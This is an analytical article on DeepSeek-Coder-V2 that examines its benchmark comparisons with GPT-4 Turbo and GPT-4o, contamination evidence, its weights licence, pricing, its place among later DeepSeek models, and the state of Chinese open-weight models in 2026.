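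The result also depends on the version of GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 beat the November 2023 version on nine of the 13 tests, including LiveCodeBench (43.4% to 37.1%). It lost on Defects4J, SWE-bench and the two CRUXEval tasks, which were weaknesses against both versions.

These tests are of little use for comparing the leading models of 2026. Models already scored close to the maximum on HumanEval and GSM8K in 2024, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels a later, human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks "Flawed".

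### Why the Aider result was different

Zhu and colleagues list Aider, Defects4J and SWE-bench as tests of fixing code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 beat GPT-4 Turbo only on Aider, but by a large margin, solving 98 of the 133 exercises to GPT-4 Turbo's 85.

The test is closer to HumanEval than to the other two. Aider describes each task as a Python exercise from Exercism, a website for learning to program. The model gets a file with empty functions and a description of what they should do. If its first attempt fails, it gets the test results and one more try. It doesn't have to find a bug in a large project or understand someone else's code.

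The answer format may also have helped DeepSeek's models. Aider can prompt a model to return either the whole file, which is simpler, or only the changed lines, which saves time but fails if the model doesn't describe the edit exactly. Zhu and colleagues used the whole-file format for DeepSeek's models and don't report which format the other models used. If GPT-4 Turbo had to return only the changed lines, some of its failures may have been formatting mistakes.

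### SWE-bench and the tool around the model

SWE-bench gives a model a whole codebase and a problem report from GitHub. The model writes a patch, and tests it hasn't seen determine whether the patch works. A language model can't open or search files by itself, so its score also depends on the tool that finds the relevant code, shows it to the model and applies the changes.

Zhu and colleagues do not name the tool they used for SWE-bench or say which set of tasks they ran, but their scores indicate that they used Lite. This selection has 300 of the full set's 2,294 tasks and is cheaper to run. With 300 tasks, each is worth a third of a percentage point, so every score rounded to one decimal place must end in .0, .3 or .7. All nine scores in the paper do. If they did use Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved 38 issues and GPT-4 Turbo resolved 55.

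A different tool could account for much of that gap. In Aider's (2024) run of the same 300 tasks, GPT-4o resolved 20.3% in a single attempt. The score rose to 25.0% when a program checked each patch for obvious faults, such as breaking tests that had passed before, and had the model try again if it found any. Those retries added 4.7 points, almost as much as GPT-4 Turbo's lead of 5.6 points.

DeepSeek's figures may not all come from the same tool. Aider's page lists Claude 3 Opus at 11.7% with the tool SWE-agent, exactly the figure in DeepSeek's paper, so DeepSeek either used SWE-agent or copied a published score. The older version of GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher than the newer one, 22.7% to 18.3%, which is odd because the newer one was much better at contest problems. The SWE-bench team later added a leaderboard on which every model uses the same minimal tool, to allow an "apples-to-apples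 comparison".

Zhu and colleagues blame the low SWE-bench score on weak instruction-following, meaning that the model was worse than GPT-4 Turbo at following long or complicated requests exactly. This is plausible, because tools like SWE-agent give the model detailed rules for which commands to use and how to write them, and one badly formed command can waste a step. But the paper doesn't test this skill in isolation, and weak instruction-following would not explain the CRUXEval results, where the instructions are simple.

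*SWE-bench-java* (Zan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides a little outside evidence. It tested several models with the same tool, SWE-agent, on 91 issues from Java projects. A July 2024 update of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved seven issues and GPT-4o resolved six. DeepSeek-V2, the general model, resolved the most, with nine. It did better than the code model on the project with the longest issue descriptions and worse on the project with the shortest. That fits DeepSeek's explanation, since long descriptions require more language ability.

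However, the numbers are too small to settle the matter. The two DeepSeek models were only two issues apart, and Zan and colleagues warn that they set up the tool "rather hastily" and did not prepare a working environment for every project. At most, their result shows that GPT-4o's 14-point lead in DeepSeek's paper did not reappear when both models used the same tool on a different set of problems.

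### Tests by outsiders

DeepSeek ran or chose all the comparisons in its paper, so results from other groups are a useful check. BigCodeBench tests whether a model can write Python programs that combine functions from many libraries. In its "complete" version, the model continues a program from a detailed description, and in its "instruct" version, it works from a shorter plain-language request. DS1000 is a set of 1,000 data-science problems.

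| Test | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, complete | 59.7% | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| BigCodeBench, instruct | 48.2% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| DS1000 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 59.9% |

The GPT-4o score on DS1000 is for a later version, from August 2024. The DeepSeek entry there is labeled "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), so it may predate the reinforcement learning stage.

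The best independent evidence that the two models were comparable comes from Hugging Face's *task no tie* ratings, which are based on BigCodeBench. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is rated 1193 and GPT-4 Turbo 1171, each with a margin of error of about four points, so the lead is probably real but very small. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point lead means that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would have solved about 53% of the tasks that only one of the two models solved. GPT-4o is rated 1224.

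On BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 quickly lost its advantage over DeepSeek's general chat model. The original DeepSeek-V2 chat model scored 49.0% on the complete version of the benchmark. An update from 28 June, eleven days after DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came out, scored 59.4%, almost the same as the code model.

Chatbot Arena instead rates models by the votes of visitors, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues' paper *Chatbot Arena* counts over 1.5 million votes, about 280,000 of them on coding questions. In July 2024, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 ranked 21st overall, behind Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller open-weight model from Google.

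DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did much better on coding questions. Its rating was the tenth highest, but the site gives models the same rank when their ratings are too close to separate. It therefore shared fifth place with Claude 3 Opus and the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which both had slightly higher ratings. No other open-weight model ranked as high on coding.

The Arena's questions come from users and keep changing, so a model can't do well by memorizing a fixed set of answers. But voters may not run the code, so a clear, well-laid-out answer can win even if it contains a bug. The coding rank is therefore good evidence that programmers found the model's answers about as useful as GPT-4 Turbo's, but weaker evidence that its code was equally correct.

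### Contamination

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 won mainly on older tests whose problems and solutions had been on the internet for years, so some of its lead could have come from contamination. For the first model, DeepSeek had filtered code that matched such tests out of the training data. Zhu and colleagues do not include this filter in their list of those reused for the second model. They may have left it out of the description, as many developers did. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) found that only two of the models it tested came with any account of such filtering.

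Even a filter for exact matches would miss a reworded problem. For *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), researchers rewrote the HumanEval problems so that standard checks would not recognise them, then trained Code Llama on the result. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on the original test rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the 67.0% they give for GPT-4. They trained on the test deliberately, so this is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the effect of accidental contamination.

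Evidence on accidental contamination is mixed. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found traces of HumanEval and MBPP in the Stack, the public code collection behind StarCoder, although its creators had filtered out exact matches. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) found hardly any near-copies of the official HumanEval solutions in the answers of StarCoder and two similar models, but more in those of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models may therefore have benefited from contamination too, so it did not necessarily favour DeepSeek.

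*Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether code models, including the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, had memorised the HumanEval and MBPP problems. It generated new variants of the problems and compared each model's scores on the old and new ones. A model that had memorised the originals would do unusually badly on the variants. Only Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B consistently stood out. This is mildly reassuring about the larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which DeepSeek trained in the same way as the Lite model. However, the method finds models that differ from the rest, so it would miss contamination that all of them shared.

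New problems are a better check. *ELABORATION* (2025) tested models on contest problems they might have seen in training and on later ones. The first DeepSeek-Coder's 33-billion-parameter model fell from 30.6% to 20.7%, losing about a third of its score, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 39.9% to 32.8%, losing less than a fifth. The later problems may also have been harder, but that would have affected both models.

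Zhu and colleagues limited DeepSeek-Coder-V2's LiveCodeBench test to problems from December 2023 onwards, because the model's GitHub training code came from repositories created before November. As with the first model, the training data could still have included newer files. BigCodeBench does not have this problem, since its tasks came out in June 2024, the same month as the model. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was 2.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on LiveCodeBench and level or slightly ahead on BigCodeBench. Contamination may well have raised its HumanEval score, but it can't explain why the model kept up with GPT-4 Turbo on problems that were new to both.

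## Licence, reception and the gap between Chinese open models and closed ones

Anyone could now download a model about as good as GPT-4 Turbo at writing short programs. Two licences governed its use. DeepSeek released the code in its repository under the MIT License, an open-source licence that allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. It released the weights (the trained parameters) under its own DeepSeek License, dated 23 October 2023, ten days before the first DeepSeek-Coder came out (DeepSeek, 2023).

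### What the licence allowed

The DeepSeek License grants a perpetual, worldwide right to copy, modify and distribute the model, free of charge and with no limit on a company's revenue or number of users. A company can run the model on its own servers and sell access to it. DeepSeek claims no rights in the code the model generates, but it makes users responsible for that code and for any copyrighted work or personal information in the model.

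The licence bans military use "in any way", as well as using the model for harming minors, defamation, harmful falsehoods or discrimination. Its ban on "fully automated decision making" could affect ordinary companies, because it applies whenever a decision harms someone's legal rights or changes a binding obligation. A letting agency couldn't have the model cancel tenancies without a person involved. The bans also cover the model's output, so a defence contractor that used the model to write software for a military drone would probably break the licence, even if the drone never ran the model.

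Anyone who distributes the model or sells access to it must write these bans into their own contracts and give recipients a copy of the licence. They may add other terms, and they don't have to publish their modified versions.

The same duties apply to "derivatives", which the licence defines broadly to include any model trained on DeepSeek-Coder-V2's output to make it perform similarly, a practice known as distillation. For example, a company could have the model write solutions to 50,000 programming exercises and sell them as a textbook, and DeepSeek would claim no rights in them. But if the company used the solutions to train a small model to imitate DeepSeek's, the small model would be a derivative, even though it contained none of DeepSeek's weights. The company would then have to include the bans in its own customers' contracts.

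Chinese law governs the licence, and only the courts in Hangzhou can hear disputes. DeepSeek also reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise". DeepSeek could cut off a customer of its own online service, but it would have no obvious way to stop a copy running on someone else's server.

Zhu and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that the licence allowed "unrestricted commercial use", because commercial use was free but came with restrictions. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek had released the model under the MIT License, but that licence covered only the code. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of software projects, also incorrectly lists the whole project as MIT. DeepSeek's model card gives both licences correctly.

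### Was it open source?

DeepSeek called the model open source, but the Hugging Face user JLouisBiz objected in *Please make it truly Open Source or remove the misleading statements*. JLouisBiz compared the licence clause by clause with the Open Source Definition, the standard kept by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. The definition doesn't allow a licence to exclude any field of use, and the DeepSeek License excludes military use, which is enough to disqualify it. JLouisBiz also objected to the duty to pass the bans on and to DeepSeek's right to restrict use remotely, but accepted that the choice of Chinese law and the lack of a warranty were compatible with free software.

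The European Open Source AI Index, which checks what developers publish, found that DeepSeek had released the weights but neither the training data nor the training code, so a different licence would not have made the whole project open. Outsiders could run and adapt the model, but they couldn't rebuild it. They also couldn't search its training data for test problems, which is one reason the question of contamination is so hard to settle.

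DeepSeek later gave up its custom licence. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, under the MIT License and told users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" In the same announcement, DeepSeek (2025) allowed customers to train other models on the output of its online service. The first version of its general model V3 had a custom licence, but the March 2025 update used the MIT License, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that an MIT licence alone did not make R1 open source AI.

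### Reception, price and use

Most of the press coverage in June 2024 repeated DeepSeek's figures. VentureBeat presented the scores as a sign that open code models were "closing in on" the best closed ones. The Decoder attributed the scores to DeepSeek and mentioned the model's weakness at following instructions, but told readers they could use the model "without restrictions". Neither outlet described any tests of its own.

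Aider's makers tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and, by 21 June, four days after its release, listed it among the four models that Aider "works best with". The list also included GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's Claude models, but not GPT-4 Turbo.

The price attracted developers too. Few people had the eight-processor server that the full model needed, so most would have used DeepSeek's API, which lets programs send requests to a model on the company's machines. In mid-2024, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

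A request with 20,000 tokens of code and a 1,000-token reply cost about 0.3 cents with DeepSeek and 23 cents with GPT-4 Turbo. Coding tools often resend the same files, and in August DeepSeek cut the price of repeated input to $0.014 per million tokens. Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek API introduces Context Caching on Disk*, called this the simplest possible pricing because it applied to all users automatically.

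It is harder to tell how many people used the model. On GitHub, where users can star a project to bookmark it, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had 312 stars on 18 June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 4,100 by the end of January 2025. Some of the later stars probably came from people who had just heard of R1, and a star doesn't mean someone ran the model.

### From code model to general model

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had a short life as a separate product. The dates below come mostly from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

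| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
| 28 June 2024 | Updated general chat model, built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2's base version |
| 24 July 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-Coder-V2, through the API only |
| 5 September 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5, which merges the two, and the weights of the July update |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |

DeepSeek's general chat model caught up with the code model on BigCodeBench after eleven days because the June update replaced its base model with the code model's (DeepSeek, 2024). The extra training on code and mathematics had produced a better starting point for a general assistant, despite the loss of some factual knowledge.

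DeepSeek waited six weeks to release the weights of its July update to DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In *Plans for Upgrading to Deepseek Coder v2 0724*, a thread on Hugging Face, users who wanted to run the update on their own machines repeatedly asked when they could download it. DeepSeek uploaded the files on the day it replaced the model with V2.5, a general model. From then on, customers who requested the code model by name got V2.5.

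V2.5 did better than both its predecessors on most of DeepSeek's tests. The July code model stayed slightly ahead on Aider's exercises and on HumanEval in several languages. Both models did poorly on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software.

DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch rather than from DeepSeek-Coder-V2's weights, but kept the design of many small experts and a compressed cache for long inputs. R1 started from V3 and learned to reason through GRPO, which DeepSeek had also used for the code model. For code and mathematics, R1's training relied on direct checks of the answers instead of the reward model's scores used for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Qihao Zhu, Daya Guo, Zhihong Shao and Dejian Yang, the four lead authors on the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 paper, also worked on R1.

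### How far behind was DeepSeek in June 2024?

The answer depends on the OpenAI model and the kind of task. The last column uses the 13 tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

| OpenAI model | Release | Time before DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Tests DeepSeek-Coder-V2 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, first version | 6 November 2023 | 7 months | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 9 April 2024 | 10 weeks | 7 |
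| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 weeks | 4, with 1 tie |

On tests of short programs and mathematics, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 matched or slightly beat the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, so ten weeks is a fair estimate of the lag. On tests of repairing real software and predicting what code does, it scored below even the first GPT-4 Turbo, so the lag was more than seven months. Release dates are only a rough guide, because companies may finish a model well before they release it.

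DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had caught up with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had already replaced. Seven months later, DeepSeek reported that R1 performed on par with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1.

### An early sign?

Few people at the time saw DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as a warning that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap, though it is easy to read it that way after R1. In early 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* said that hardly anyone in the West except "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of the company six months earlier. Fortune (2026) dates DeepSeek's worldwide fame to V3, in December 2024.

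But a few people did see a wider shift. A month before DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came out, the general model it was built on led Clark (2024) to predict in *Import AI 372* that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it was for electric cars and drones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had no commercial reason to flatter a Chinese competitor. The day after the release, The Information used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as its latest example of how Chinese developers "are catching up". It contrasted this with the view of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that China was several years behind.

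Two good predictions don't show that the trend was clear. Developers often claimed the open-source lead for their new models, and when V2.5 came out in September, VentureBeat called it the new leader "just days after the last one was claimed". DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was better evidence than most such announcements, because outsiders' tests on new problems broadly supported the company's claim. But because it was one company's model, it was stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about Chinese developers in general.

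DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was also a specialist, and its overall rank on Chatbot Arena was low. DeepSeek used it to improve its general model within two weeks, and R1's reasoning came from more training on problems whose answers a program can check, as in coding and mathematics. This counts against the view, reasonable at the time, that DeepSeek had caught up only in those two subjects.

Copying from American models is another possible explanation. There is little public evidence about DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and the most direct comes from a June 2024 discussion on Slashdot, a technology forum. One user wrote that many of the model's answers matched ChatGPT's word for word, but posted no examples. Another had noticed something similar and wondered whether DeepSeek was secretly passing questions to ChatGPT. After more testing, this user decided it "most definitely" was not, but thought it might have trained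 on ChatGPT's answers. A third downloaded the model and reported that its answers were not identical to ChatGPT's.

Some text from ChatGPT very probably reached the model, since by 2023 people were posting it all over the web and GitHub. This incidental exposure differs from deliberate distillation. Zhu and colleagues name GitHub and Common Crawl as the sources of the new code and mathematics data, and trace the instruction examples only to DeepSeek's earlier models. If GPT-4 wrote some of those examples, that could explain similar wording, but it would not explain the model's efficiency, because OpenAI had published no design for DeepSeek to copy.

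OpenAI and Anthropic have since accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models, as Fortune reported in June 2026. Those accusations are not evidence about a model from 2024. DeepSeek has relaxed its own terms for distillation since 2023, when it attached conditions to models trained on its output. Since R1, it has encouraged people to train such models.

### The gap in late 2026

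The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones. In the summer of 2025, Willison already called China's lead among open-weight models "undeniable".

DeepSeek released a preview of its two V4 models in April 2026 and the finished version of the smaller one, V4 Flash, on 31 July. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported that V4 Flash came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding and autonomous software tasks. V4 Flash cost 28 cents per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8. DeepSeek had charged the same price for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 two years earlier.

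How close the models look still depends heavily on the test. V4.1 Flash, which followed in September, scored 90.6% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, but 31.2% on version 4.0. An update five weeks later raised its score on version 4.0 to 42.3%. On version 2.1, even a much stronger model could lead it by at most 9.4 points, and HumanEval left similarly little room to separate strong models in 2024.

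For many developers, a model that is some months behind is good enough. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, DeepSeek's models were the most-used open-weight family between November 2024 and November 2025. The October 2026 update of V4.1 Flash was the most-used model of any kind there in the week after its release. Some governments have restricted DeepSeek's products. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek's AI from their devices, with exceptions for purposes such as research. Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered DeepSeek's products removed from all Australian government systems.
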